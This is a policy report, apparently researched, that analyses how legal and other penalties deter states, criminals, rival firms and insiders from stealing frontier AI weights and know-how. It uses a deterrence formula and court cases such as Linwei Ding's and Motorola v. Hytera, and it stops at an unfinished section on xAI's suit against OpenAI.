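# What states, criminals, rival firms and insiders risk when they are caught stealing frontier AI

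## What does a thief of AI secrets risk besides money?

A frontier AI model is one that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its day. Only a few companies build them, each model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, and much of what goes into one is secret. This attracts thieves ranging from a single employee with a laptop to a foreign intelligence service, and the consequences of getting caught vary just as widely. An employee can go to prison, and a rival company can lose a lawsuit or its access to a market. A hacker may live in a country that will not hand over suspects. Under a rule known as sovereign immunity, one country's courts generally cannot try another country's government.

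The differences matter because the threat of punishment can deter only a thief who expects to face it. Against anyone else, the owner of the secret has to rely on security.

### What there is to steal

The most obvious target is a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the US research organisation RAND (2024), lists 38 ways someone might try to steal them, from guessing passwords to bribing staff. A thief who copies the weights gets the model without the computing power, data and research needed to train it. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model when RAND was writing, reportedly cost $78 million to train. To run a stolen copy of such a model, the thief would need its architecture (the structure it had before training), which the weights may reveal, and computing power, which RAND priced at under half a cent for roughly 750 words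 of text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), points out that a thief could also remove the safeguards, and would face none of the legal and commercial pressure that restrains a legitimate developer.

Algorithmic insights are the techniques and know-how behind AI progress. Better techniques halved the computing power that language models needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, according to *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026). These secrets are found in code, documents, conversations and people's heads, and some of the best are very short. Experts at a workshop run by the same team thought an idea as important as the attention mechanism, which underlies today's language models, could leak through an overheard phone call.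 A thief needs computers and engineers to apply an insight, but can then use it in every model they build, whereas stolen weights yield one model.

Someone can also copy a model's capabilities without breaking into the company that owns it. In distillation, a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one, which anybody with an account can collect. Adversarial distillation means doing this at scale against the owner's terms. The owner sells the outputs but objects to their use in training another model. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA accused six China-based firms of large adversarial distillation campaigns against the Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models.

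### Four kinds of attacker

States steal through their intelligence services and through people those services direct. They can spend more than any company. RAND cites a US military budget of at least $3.7 billion for cyber operations in 2020, and a remark by the then director of the FBI implying that China had more than 175,000 hackers.

Criminals want money, and so far they have made it mostly by reselling access to AI models. Greig (2026) reported in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* that the hackers who broke into Fireworks AI, a company that runs and trains models for other businesses, in October 2026 were part of a wider wave of such thefts. The thieves steal the credentials that businesses use to access large models and sell that access, and the victims are billed for the use. Google's investigators saw fraudulent charges above $100,000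 in a single day.

Rival firms want to develop a competing product faster. They can hire staff who bring files with them, buy secrets from a go-between, or distil a competitor's model. Insiders are employees or contractors who use their legitimate access to steal. US prosecutors charged one Google engineer, Linwei Ding, with taking AI trade secrets. Experts interviewed by RAND generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk. The four kinds of thief can overlap, since an insider may be working for a rival firm, which may in turn be working for a state.

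RAND sorts attackers another way, into five levels of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, based on an operation's resources and skills. Each level includes everything that the levels below it can do. OC5 covers highly resourced operations by states, while OC3 includes hackers, terrorists and disgruntled employees. The scale helps a company decide how strong its defences must be, but it doesn't measure what attackers fear. A disgruntled employee in California and a hacker abroad can share a level, though the police could arrest the employee tomorrow and may never catch the hacker. RAND's experts did have to consider whether an attacker would be willing to take the risk when they scored how feasible each method of attack was. But each score combines that willingness with technical ability, so readers can't tell how much fear affected it.

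### What getting caught can cost

Every theft costs money to carry out, whether for salaries, servers, a bribe or an unpublished software flaw. Non-monetary cost is what the attacker also stands to lose by getting caught. The name is a little loose because these losses can include money, such as damages in a lawsuit, but the attacker incurs them only if someone works out who did it.

Prison is the heaviest penalty for a person. Even without prison, a person can lose their career, which matters a lot in a field with few top employers, and their freedom to travel. A suspect who stays in their home country may avoid arrest for life, but can never again safely visit a country that would hand them over. Companies face lawsuits and damage to their reputation with customers, investors and the researchers they hope to recruit. Governments can also impose sanctions on companies and individuals, freezing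 their assets or cutting them off from suppliers.

A state can expect diplomatic retaliation, such as public accusation, expelled diplomats or trade measures. It also risks exposing its methods. RAND notes that states build attack tools for repeated use. Once a victim discovers how the intruders got in, it can close the gap and warn others, and the intelligence service may lose access to targets unrelated to AI.

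### A model of deterrence

A simple calculation puts these penalties on a common footing. It is a version of the reasoning that economists have long applied to crime:

> expected cost = *p* × (*r*₁*L*₁ + *r*₂*L*₂ + … + *r*ₙ*L*ₙ)

Here *p* is the probability of attribution, meaning the chance that someone establishes who carried out the theft, and for whom. Each possible penalty then has two numbers of its own. The reach, *r*, is the chance that anyone can actually impose that penalty on an attacker they have identified. The loss, *L*, is how bad the penalty would be, as the attacker values it. Multiplying reach by loss for each penalty, adding up the results and multiplying the total by *p* gives the expected cost. The attacker holds off when

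> expected cost + *K* > *G*

where *K* is what the operation itself costs to run and *G* is the expected gain: the value of the secret to the attacker, times the chance of getting it.

Skilled attackers are hard to identify. According to RAND, most intrusions by the most capable groups last for years before anyone discovers them, and many of the national security experts it consulted said that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public. An employee who downloads files under their own login is much easier to identify, but one who describes an idea over dinner leaves no log, so *p* depends on what the thief takes as well as on who the thief is.

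Each penalty has a separate number for reach because the requirements differ. Prison requires custody and proof that satisfies a criminal court. Sanctions require neither, and a government can base them on intelligence it never publishes. For a hacker in a country that refuses extradition, the reach of a prison sentence may be close to zero while the reach of a travel restriction stays high.

The loss has to be measured by how much it matters to the attacker, because a ban from the US market could ruin a firm that sells mostly to Americans but might barely affect one with no American customers. It is also easy to overestimate what an operation costs a state. RAND gives the example of an analyst who estimates the cost of an attack from the price of buying or developing a way into the Chrome browser, say $500,000. A state that already owns such a tool pays far less to use it again.

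Because the terms are multiplied, a low value for one can cancel out a high value for another. For example, doubling the maximum sentence for stealing trade secrets doesn't change the risk for a thief whom no court can reach.

Of all these quantities, reach is likely to differ most between the four kinds of attacker. Attribution varies too, but investigators regularly identify skilled attackers. Fireworks discovered the first intrusion on October 6, 2026, and by November 9 its investigators had linked it to a well-known criminal group. The three US agencies publicly named the six firms. Neither identification was enough by itself to bring anyone to court. Any further consequences depend on where the attacker lives, what it owns abroad and which government backs it, and those facts can reduce the reach of a whole class of penalties to almost zero. Insiders are generally easier to reach, because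 they usually have a home address, a bank account and an employer in the country whose laws they broke.

The model simplifies how people behave. It uses the attacker's own estimate of each number, and attackers can misjudge how well they have covered their tracks. Someone who steals out of anger may not make any estimates at all.

### Punishment and denial

Defenders can deter theft in two ways. Deterrence by punishment makes the attacker expect a penalty afterwards, by raising the chance that the thief is identified, the chance that a penalty can reach them, or the size of their loss. Deterrence by denial makes the attack likely to fail, which lowers the expected gain and usually means the attacker needs more people, better tools and more patience. Some measures do both. For example, a system that records who opened which file can stop a theft in progress and can also identify the thief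 a month later.

The large advantage of denial is that it does not depend on who the attacker is, where they live or what they fear. Good security will still stop some of the attackers it fails to discourage.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues (2026) set out five levels of protection for algorithmic insights, matched to five levels of attacker. The lower levels are largely ordinary good practice. The top two could require isolated facilities, intensive vetting of staff and limits on remote work, travel and communication, possibly with government help. Restricting how researchers talk to each other would probably slow their work. Weights are easier to protect because they can be kept in one place, but *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, still ranks securing them against top-tier adversaries among the hardest problems in AI security. Bengio and colleagues cite research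 indicating that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated attackers, and they expect that securing hardware supply chains and facilities would take years.

So denial is weakest against the best-resourced states, which are also the attackers no foreign court can try. This is the main reason to ask how far punishment can deter each kind of attacker.

### Has anyone stolen a frontier model?

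There is almost no direct evidence of what happens to people who steal a frontier model's weights. Bengio and colleagues wrote that, as of December 2025, there were no confirmed and publicly documented thefts of model weights, although intruders had breached leading AI companies in other ways, for instance by getting into Microsoft's email systems.

That statement depends on a narrow meaning of theft. In 2024 RAND had already counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. It cited a Meta language model in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in early 2024. Meta had been giving its model to approved researchers when a copy appeared online, so that leak was closer to a breach of trust than to a break-in.

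In the Fireworks breach, criminals reached somebody's unfinished model weights. The company's first notice reported no sign that anyone had got into customers' models or datasets. In November it revised this, saying the intrusion had affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" for a limited set of accounts, as quoted in Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). Two Chinese-language reports, 林's *警惕AI資安風險* (2026) and 杨's *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (2026), specify that the incomplete models included unfinished weights. It is less clear whether the thieves kept a copy or whose models these were, and nothing in the coverage connects the models to a frontier developer. The thieves usually resold access, so the weights may not have been their target.

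The December 2025 statement still seems to hold in early December 2026 for the finished weights of a leading closed model. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because the best state operations rarely come to light and an undetected theft of weights would not appear in the public record.

The evidence about consequences therefore comes mostly from people and organisations that stole source code, chip designs, confidential documents, or commercial secrets from industries far from AI, rather than model weights. Much of it should also apply to stealing weights, because the thief would face many of the same courts, sanctions offices and intelligence agencies. But if a frontier model is worth far more to a thief than engineering drawings are, a penalty large enough to deter theft of the drawings may be too small to deter theft of the model.

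## What happens to an insider who is caught?

Insiders are the easiest thieves for police and courts to reach. The fullest test so far is the case of Linwei Ding, a Google engineer who copied thousands of pages about the company's AI supercomputers. A jury convicted him of offences that each carry up to 15 years in prison, and he was sentenced to one year less a day.

### How Google found out about Ding

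Ding joined Google in 2019 and worked on the systems that link thousands of AI chips to train one large model. In May 2022 he began talks about becoming chief technology officer of a start-up in Beijing, and started copying internal documents. He pasted text and screenshots from them into the notes app on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal cloud account. By spring 2023 he had transferred 1,255 documents, or about 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer's AI secrets case*. The government counted 105 of the documents as trade secrets. According to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, they covered the design of Google's own AI chips and networking cards, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. These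 are used to train models, and the documents did not include any model's weights.

The start-up offered him about $14,000 a month. He left it in 2023 to found his own company, Zhisuan. That November, he signed over 7 percent of Zhisuan to an incubator that normally paid $300,000 for such a stake. At that price, the whole company would have been worth roughly $4.3 million.

The Wire China, a news magazine about China's economy, describes how Google missed all this for a year and a half. Pasting the text removed the labels that Google's monitoring software looked for. Ding gave his badge to an intern, who swiped it at the office while Ding was in China raising money. In early December 2023 the company's security staff noticed 66 uploaded files. An investigator questioned Ding by video call, apparently without realising he was in China, had him sign a statement that he had deleted any confidential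 files, and closed the case. Google learned the rest in late December, when somebody outside the company told it that Ding had pitched Zhisuan on stage in Beijing. In one of his slides, he promised to "replicate and upgrade" Google's computing platform.

By then Ding was back in California, with a one-way ticket to Beijing for January 7, 2024. Google called in the FBI on January 5. Agents searched his home the next day and confiscated his passport.

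He was easy to identify once people looked, because he had used his own laptop and accounts. But they looked properly only because he had publicly drawn attention to himself. An insider who took the same files and kept quiet might well have got away with it, so the case is good evidence that courts can hold an insider accountable but much weaker evidence that companies will detect one.

### Two offences and a missing intent

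Federal prosecutors can choose between two charges. Theft of trade secrets, under section 1832 of Title 18 of the US Code, means taking a trade secret for the economic benefit of someone other than its owner, knowing or intending that this will injure the owner. Economic espionage, under section 1831, requires proof that the thief knew or intended that the theft would benefit a foreign government, or a body or agent acting for one. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) gives the maximum penalties for an individual as 10 years in prison and a fine of $250,000 for each count of theft, and 15 years and $5 million for each count of economic espionage.

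Authorities arrested Ding in March 2024 on four counts of theft, the Justice Department announced in *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*. In February 2025 prosecutors expanded the case to 14 counts, charging him with economic espionage and theft of trade secrets for each of seven categories of stolen secrets. On January 29, 2026, after an 11-day trial and less than three hours of deliberation, the jury convicted him on every count.

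Courthouse News reported that the judge, Vince Chhabria, had ruled before the trial that section 1831 does not require a foreign government to have sponsored or coordinated the theft. That helped prosecutors, who had no evidence that a Chinese official had directed Ding, but they still had to prove what he knew or intended. Jurors heard that in late 2023 he had applied to a government talent programme in Shanghai, writing that he would help China reach the international level in computing power. They also heard that he intended to help two state-controlled organisations with an AI supercomputer and custom chips.

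The dates were a problem for prosecutors because Ding had finished uploading the files in April 2023, but the evidence of his interest in working with the Chinese state came from the following autumn. At a hearing in June 2026, prosecutors argued that a jury could find he had planned from as early as May 2022 to make his company succeed through a partnership with the state. They also argued that the crime had continued into December 2023, when he downloaded the files from the cloud to his own computer. Chhabria was unconvinced because, in his view, Ding had completed the theft by April and prosecutors had never told the jury that the December download was also a theft. Ding's lawyer said prosecutors could have fixed the problem at trial with a few sentences.

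On August 20 Chhabria acquitted Ding of all seven counts of economic espionage but let the seven theft convictions stand. According to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026), Chhabria reasoned that nothing at trial indicated that Ding's colleagues in China had government ties, or that Ding meant to give secrets to anyone in the government. At most, Chhabria found, Ding had developed "an intent to make money off the Chinese government" by the last months of 2023.

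Some of this is due to how prosecutors argued one case, and they could argue the next one differently, but the underlying difficulty is likely to recur. An engineer who steals to found a company may not know for a year or more who its customers will be, and section 1831 covers only what he knew or intended when he committed the theft. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer's espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* also stresses that a private company in China is not the Chinese government. So an insider who steals for such a company may well face only the lesser charge. The same article notes that prosecutors can appeal against this kind of acquittal, although the standard is demanding.

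### Why the sentence turns on the loss

Chhabria sentenced Ding on September 1, 2026. Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026) reported a prison term of one year minus one day, two years of supervised release, nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine. Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) put the fine at $25,000, but either amount is small compared with the legal maximum.

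Seven theft counts at 10 years each add up to 70 years, but that total means little, because judges usually let the terms for separate counts run at the same time. They start from the US Sentencing Guidelines, which they must consult but need not follow. The guidelines give each crime an offence level, add or subtract levels for the circumstances, and convert the total into a range of months. For theft and fraud, the circumstance that usually matters most is the victim's financial loss. A thief with no criminal record who steals a trade secret starts at level 6. Under the loss table that took effect in November 2015, and before any other adjustment, the ranges work out like this:

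| Loss | Levels added | Guideline range |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0–6 months |
| Over $550,000 | 14 | 33–41 months |
| Over $1.5 million | 16 | 41–51 months |
| Over $65 million | 24 | 97–121 months |
| Over $550 million | 30 | 188–235 months |

Stealing the same files can therefore lead to anything from no prison time to more than 15 years, depending on the loss figure the judge accepts. Loss is the greater of the actual loss and the loss the thief purposely sought to inflict. For trade secrets, a judge may estimate it from what the information cost to develop or how much value it lost because of the theft.

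These measures can produce very different results when someone has copied a secret but not used it. Google still had its documents after Ding took them, and Zhisuan never built a product that could win its customers. His lawyers argued that the actual loss was zero and that prosecutors could not show he had meant to cause any. They put his sentencing range at zero to six months and asked for three months of home confinement and no restitution, according to MLex's *Ex-Google engineer seeks home confinement in trade secrets case* (2026). Prosecutors relied on intended loss, but the defence could cite the judge's finding that Ding never used the documents to build anything and seemed incapable of getting his start-up off the ground. The summary of the August ruling in Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes a description of the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized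 and feeble".

The prosecution and defence had disputed the value of the documents since the trial. Law360's *USA v. Ding*, a running record of the case, reports that prosecutors called witnesses in mid-January to establish that Google's technology was secret and extremely valuable. Later that month, a defence expert told the jury that the documents would not let anyone replicate the technology and had minimal value to competitors. The jury found that Ding had stolen trade secrets, but this did not settle the documents' value, because a document can qualify as a trade secret without being worth millions.

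Chhabria sentenced Ding to about double the top of the range the defence proposed and ordered restitution that the defence had opposed. But he in effect punished Ding for a clumsy theft that came to nothing, and the sentence was still far below what the guidelines would have suggested if he had counted Google's development costs as the loss.

Someone who stole the weights of a frontier model might face a much longer sentence. The company would still have its copy, as Google did, but accountants can document what a finished model cost to develop, and a thief can run it without first building a supercomputer. If a court counted only the $78 million that GPT-4 reportedly cost to train, the table would give a range of roughly eight to ten years. No court has yet had to decide whether development cost is the right measure of loss for stolen weights, and a defendant who had never run the model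 would surely make the same argument as Ding.

### How other insiders fared

Ding's sentence is not unusually light. Anthony Levandowski, an engineer on Google's self-driving car project, downloaded thousands of files in 2016 as he prepared to leave. He later pleaded guilty to stealing one of them, a weekly progress update, intending to use it to benefit himself and Uber. Prosecutors dropped the other 32 counts. He accepted that a reasonable estimate of the loss was up to $1.5 million, according to the Justice Department's *Former Uber Executive Sentenced To 18 Months In Jail*. The *United States' Sentencing Memo* (2020) asked for 27 months, the middle of his guideline range, and cited the need to deter others. The judge called it "the biggest trade secret crime I have ever seen" and gave him 18 months. The start of his prison term was delayed because of the COVID-19 pandemic, and President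 Trump pardoned him in January 2021 before he had served any of it.

Peter Kim had worked for the chip company Broadcom for more than 20 years when he copied over 500 files in his last days there, in July 2020. Less than two weeks later he started work at a Chinese start-up that hoped to compete with Broadcom, and he repeatedly consulted the files in his new job. Prosecutors charged him with 18 counts, and he pleaded guilty to three. He was sentenced to eight months in prison, as the Justice Department's *Former Broadcom Engineer Sentenced To Eight Months In Prison* reported, and ordered to pay a fine and restitution.

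Kim used the secrets he took but got a shorter sentence than Ding, who apparently never used his. Kim also pleaded guilty, which lowers the recommended term under the sentencing guidelines, while Ding went to trial. In 2026 an Israeli citizen working in Arizona admitted conspiring to steal semiconductor design data and was sentenced to time served, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Israeli citizen sentenced after pleading guilty in US trade secret case*.

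Some insiders get longer terms, particularly when the secrets have military uses. Chenguang Gong, an engineer in southern California, got 46 months and a $100,000 fine for stealing technology that the US government uses to detect missile launches, according to the Justice Department's *Bay Area Man Sentenced to Nearly 4 Years in Prison*. Dongfan Chung, a former Boeing engineer whom a judge convicted of economic espionage for China, received more than 15 years in 2010. Prosecutors could prove Chung's link to a foreign government, but such a link was missing in Ding's case.

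Since terms for separate counts usually run together, the 10-year maximum for a single count of theft is a fairer yardstick than the total for all counts:

| Insider | Theft counts | Prison term imposed | Share of 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peter Kim | 3 | 8 months | 7% |
| Linwei Ding | 7 | 12 months less a day | 10% |
| Anthony Levandowski | 1 | 18 months (pardoned) | 15% |
| Chenguang Gong | 1 | 46 months | 38% |

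These are prominent cases, not a random sample, so the percentages are only a rough guide. Even so, an engineer who looked up what happened to people like him at technology companies would expect months in prison, or a year or two, if he got caught. The 10-year maximum is a poor estimate of *L*, the loss in the deterrence model.

### Losses besides prison

For many insiders, the damage to their careers may be worse than the prison term. Ding had already resigned when Google discovered his company, but he lost any chance of leaving on good terms. A person convicted of stealing from one AI company will struggle to get hired by another. This harm is hard to measure. A senior researcher with a large salary and years of work ahead could easily consider it worse than a year in prison, although someone who plans to start a company elsewhere would mind it much less.

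Immigration status adds another risk for the many AI engineers who are not US citizens. The Wire China noted that Ding could lose his green card, which lets him live in the US permanently. The length of his sentence may matter, because US immigration law counts a theft offence as an "aggravated felony" only if the prison term is at least one year, and that classification makes deportation very hard to fight. If his term is shorter, other parts of the definition might still cover his crime. Deportation would be much worse for an engineer whose family is settled in California than for Ding, who had been planning a permanent move to China.

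Almost 32 months passed between the FBI's search of Ding's home and his sentencing, more than twice the length of his prison term. The search involved 18 officers, a battering ram and handcuffs. Ding was free for the last part of that period because Chhabria decided after the verdict that he was not likely to flee, as Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* reported. He was still appealing against his conviction in October 2026, when the State Department sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

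Civil claims can cost an insider more than criminal fines and restitution. A criminal court fined Levandowski $95,000 and ordered him to pay about $756,000 in restitution. Separately, an arbitration panel ordered him to pay Google $179 million for breaching his obligations as an employee, and he filed for bankruptcy in March 2020. Few employees have earned enough to make such a claim worth bringing. For those who have, including some of today's best-paid AI researchers, it could be the largest penalty they face, and a presidential pardon does not cancel it.

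### The recorder at OpenAI

Google took 19 months to uncover what Ding was doing, but a more recent case at OpenAI moved much faster. On about September 30, 2026, staff found an audio recorder wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. The company worked out that it had been there since about September 28. Security cameras had filmed one of the company's engineers, Abdulrahman Alfozan, near the room on several dates, although he had no authority to attend meetings there. The FBI arrested him on October 9. This account of the OpenAI case comes from a criminal complaint summarised in the Justice Department's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), and prosecutors would have to prove its allegations.

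The engineer is charged with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept spoken conversations. The charge carries at most five years in prison, half the maximum for a single count of trade secret theft, but it may be easier to prove. Prosecutors do not have to show that anyone said anything secret in the room, that the secret had a value or that the engineer meant it for a competitor. They also do not have to show that the recorder captured a conversation, which helps them because its contents are encrypted. The case had reached only a first court appearance when the department announced it on October 13.

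If the allegations are true, the case shows one way to steal algorithmic insights that people share only in conversation. Planting a recorder and coming back for it creates physical evidence. An engineer entitled to attend the meeting could just remember what people said. OpenAI's cameras would not have detected that, and a prosecutor might struggle to show that the engineer had stolen anything.

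### Leaving before the arrest

An insider who flees before being arrested avoids prison for as long as they stay in a country that will not extradite them to the United States. Many countries either have no extradition treaty with the United States, as is the case with China, or refuse to extradite their own citizens.

An insider who is caught may flee before being charged, as Weibao Wang, a former Apple software engineer, appears to have done. According to an indictment that US prosecutors unsealed in May 2023, he took large amounts of source code and other material from Apple's self-driving car project before he left the company in 2018. He had already accepted a job with the US subsidiary of a Chinese firm that was developing the same technology. Agents searched his home in California on June 27, 2018, and found Apple's data there. He told them he had no plans to travel, but flew to Guangzhou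 that night on a one-way ticket. The grand jury charged him with six counts of stealing or trying to steal trade secrets, each with a maximum sentence of 10 years in prison. He was in China when prosecutors announced the charges.

Investigators had identified him and searched his house, but one flight cut his chance of going to prison from near certainty to almost zero. He still lost his career in the United States and risked arrest in any country that would extradite him. An engineer who already wants to build a life and a company in China may accept both.

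Ding came within a day of the same outcome. If Google had received the tip about his speech a week or two later, he would have been in Beijing before the FBI had a search warrant. While in China in late 2023, he wrote to a colleague that he would not dare go back to the US for some time, but he then went back for what he expected to be a short trip.

A company that checks a departing employee's downloads before the last day, instead of accepting a signed promise that the files are gone, gives the police a chance to act while the suspect is still in the country. Levandowski and Kim both copied files as they prepared to leave, and Ding moved his to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned. Google closed its first inquiry into Ding in early December 2023, while he was in China. If it had kept looking, the FBI could have had weeks to prepare for his return to California, rather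 than two days to stop him from leaving again.

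## What does a rival firm risk where courts can reach it?

A company with offices, customers and bank accounts in the United States can't leave the country as easily as an engineer can. If it has stolen a competitor's secrets, a court can make it hand over internal records, stop using what it took and pay hundreds of millions of dollars. But the owner of the secrets first has to prove that the company itself did something wrong, and not only the engineer it hired. Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, has so far failed to do this in its lawsuit against OpenAI.

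### The steps of a civil case

The main US law is the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, which lets the owner of a secret sue in federal court without a prosecutor. The owner only has to show that its case is more likely true than not. Sarah Tishler, a trade secret lawyer, explains the requirements in a series of posts that includes Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*. The owner must show that it had a trade secret, that it took reasonable measures to protect it, and that the defendant acquired, disclosed or used it by improper means. It is legal to work out the same technique independently or to take apart a product bought on the open market.

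The defendant usually starts by asking the judge to dismiss the case. The judge assumes that the owner's factual allegations are true and decides whether they would amount to a violation. If they would, the case moves to discovery, in which each side must give the other its relevant emails, code and other records, and witnesses answer questions under oath. Discovery is expensive even for an innocent company, and it is dangerous for one that has used stolen files, because much of the evidence is on its own computers.

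An owner who can't wait for a trial can ask for a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that stops the defendant from using the secret. The judge can make the order permanent later. An AI developer ordered to stop using a technique might have to retrain a model, which could cost more than any damages.

Damages cover the owner's losses, plus any of the thief's gains not already counted in those losses. A court can instead set a reasonable royalty, roughly what the thief would have paid for a licence. If the theft was "willful and malicious", the court can add exemplary damages of up to twice the ordinary amount, as well as the owner's legal fees.

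The exemplary damages matter a great deal for deterrence. Suppose a company gains *G* from a stolen secret, and a court measures that gain correctly. If the company only has to pay back *G*, it can hardly lose by stealing, because the worst outcome leaves it where it started. With the maximum exemplary damages it pays 3*G*. Let *q* be the chance that the owner discovers the theft, proves it and collects the money. Stealing then loses money on average if

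> *q* × 3*G* > *G*, or *q* > 1/3

This leaves out legal fees, injunctions and damage to reputation, which also make theft less attractive. But if owners catch and collect from fewer than one thief in three, even triple damages won't deter theft on their own.

### What Waymo got from Uber

Waymo, the self-driving car company that grew out of Google, sued Uber in February 2017. Uber had bought Otto, a self-driving truck start-up founded by Anthony Levandowski, the engineer who later received a prison sentence for taking one of Google's files. Gizmodo reported that Uber had offered nearly $600 million in shares for Otto. Waymo alleged that the purchase had brought its secrets into Uber, including designs for lidar, a sensor that measures distance with lasers.

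In May 2017 the judge, William Alsup, found that Uber had hired Levandowski although it "knew or should have known" that he had over 14,000 confidential Waymo files, as Fortune (2017) reported. He ordered Uber to return the files and stop its staff from using them. Uber also had to list everyone who had seen any part of them and explain why, according to Courthouse News. But Alsup criticised Waymo for claiming "broad scientific concepts and principles" as its own. Waymo had listed more than 100 secrets, and only eight were at issue at trial.

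The trial opened on February 5, 2018, and the companies settled four days later. Fortune (2018) reported that Uber gave Waymo 0.34 percent of its shares, worth about $245 million, and promised to keep Waymo's confidential information out of its hardware and software. Waymo had sought at least $1 billion and an apology in earlier talks, according to Carrier Management (2018). Uber's new chief executive instead expressed "regret" in a published statement (Khosrowshahi, *Uber and Waymo Reach Settlement*, 2018).

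The companies also agreed to hire an independent expert to examine Uber's software. In 2019 Uber warned investors that it might have to license technology from Waymo or redesign its vehicles (9to5Google, *Waymo self-driving tech used by Uber might result in licensing deal*, 2019). Waymo told Reuters that the expert's findings confirmed that Uber had misappropriated Waymo's software (Reuters, via NDTV).

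Uber gave up its self-driving unit in December 2020, but the lawsuit was only one of several reasons. The Los Angeles Times' *Uber sells its self-driving vehicles arm* (2020) also mentions a fatal crash, slow progress across the industry and pressure from investors. The unit was spending roughly $500 million a year, so the settlement equaled about six months of its spending.

Uber agreed to pay a second time in 2022. When it bought Otto, it had guaranteed that certain legal claims against Levandowski would be covered, and he argued that these included the $179 million he owed Google. *Motion Pursuant to 11 U.S.C. §§ 105(a) and 363(b)*, filed by his lawyers (Keller and Silveira, 2022), sets out a deal in which Uber would pay Google an undisclosed amount and Levandowski's bankruptcy estate another $2 million. Uber's total cost was therefore higher than the $245 million usually quoted.

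### How Motorola pursued Hytera

Hytera, a Chinese maker of two-way radios, itself directed the theft of trade secrets from Motorola. Beginning in 2006, it recruited Motorola employees and told them to take secrets that included source code, according to the US Department of Justice's *Chinese Telecommunications Company Fined $50 Million for Conspiring To Steal Technology* (2026). Hytera used the secrets to develop competing radios for a fraction of what Motorola had spent.

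Motorola Solutions sued in Chicago in 2017. Hytera had denied any wrongdoing, but by the account of Motorola Solutions (2020) it admitted during the trial that it held thousands of Motorola's confidential documents and that some of its products still contained stolen code. In 2020 the jury awarded $764.6 million. The court later reduced the damages to $543.7 million, then added interest, costs and legal fees. Motorola Solutions (2026) reported the position on July 4, 2026:

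| Item | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Trade secret damages | $407.4 million | Upheld on appeal in 2024 |
| Copyright damages | $136.3 million | Court must recalculate and reduce |
| Interest, costs and legal fees | $87.9 million | Part of the award |
| Payments towards the award | $232 million | Received |
| Royalties on older radios | $61 million | Received |
| Royalties on redesigned radios | About $116 million | Hytera is appealing |

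The trade secret damages are $135.8 million in ordinary damages and twice that in exemplary damages, the legal maximum. Including the copyright damages, ordinary damages came to about $272 million before the reduction. Six years after the verdict, Hytera has paid roughly the ordinary damages and little or none of the exemplary damages. Some of that money came through the bankruptcy proceedings of its two US subsidiaries, which began in 2020.

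Hytera can keep selling radios that use Motorola's secrets as long as it pays the royalties, which is a milder remedy than an injunction that takes the product off the market. At a hearing in July 2026, appeal judges seemed unsure whether Motorola was also entitled to royalties on the redesigned radios, according to Law360's *7th Circ. Questions Contempt On Hytera Radio Redesign*.

When Hytera started a competing lawsuit in Shenzhen, the court held it in contempt and fined it $1 million a day until it withdrew the suit, according to NTD's *Chinese Company Targeted Motorola Trade Secrets, Fined $50 Million*. In April 2024 the court also banned Hytera from selling two-way radios anywhere in the world, but an appeals court suspended the ban about two weeks later.

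### Criminal charges against a company

Prosecutors can charge a company, as well as its employees, with trade secret theft. The maximum fine for the company is $5 million or three times the value of the secret to it, whichever is greater, and that value includes the research costs it avoided. GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million to train. If a company stole a model that cost that much, and a court counted only the training cost, the maximum fine would be $234 million.

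Hytera pleaded guilty in January 2025 to conspiring to steal trade secrets, under an agreement that capped its fine at $60 million, according to the US Department of Justice's *Chinese Telecommunications Company Pleads Guilty to Conspiring To Steal Technology*. In March 2026 Judge John Tharp fined Hytera $50 million and put it on probation for five years. He found that Motorola had lost $214 million in profits, but Hytera's payments in the civil case had already covered that loss. Motorola had asked for $290.3 million, according to Shao, in *Hytera ordered to pay $50 million in US trade secret case*.

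The conditions of probation may matter more than the fine. Hytera must pay at least $100 million a year towards the civil judgment until it has paid in full, and the fine falls due only after that. Hytera had resisted paying the judgment for years, and it now risks violating its probation if it stops paying. Motorola has appealed against the sentence.

On November 24, 2026, a New York jury convicted the Chinese technology company Huawei of conspiracy to steal trade secrets and of bank fraud, but acquitted it of the most serious charge, racketeering conspiracy. KSL's *Chinese tech giant Huawei is guilty of conspiracy to steal trade secrets* puts the possible penalties in the billions of dollars, and Huawei plans to appeal. Prosecutors do not always charge the company, however. In the Uber case, they charged Levandowski but not Uber.

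### Why xAI's case against OpenAI failed

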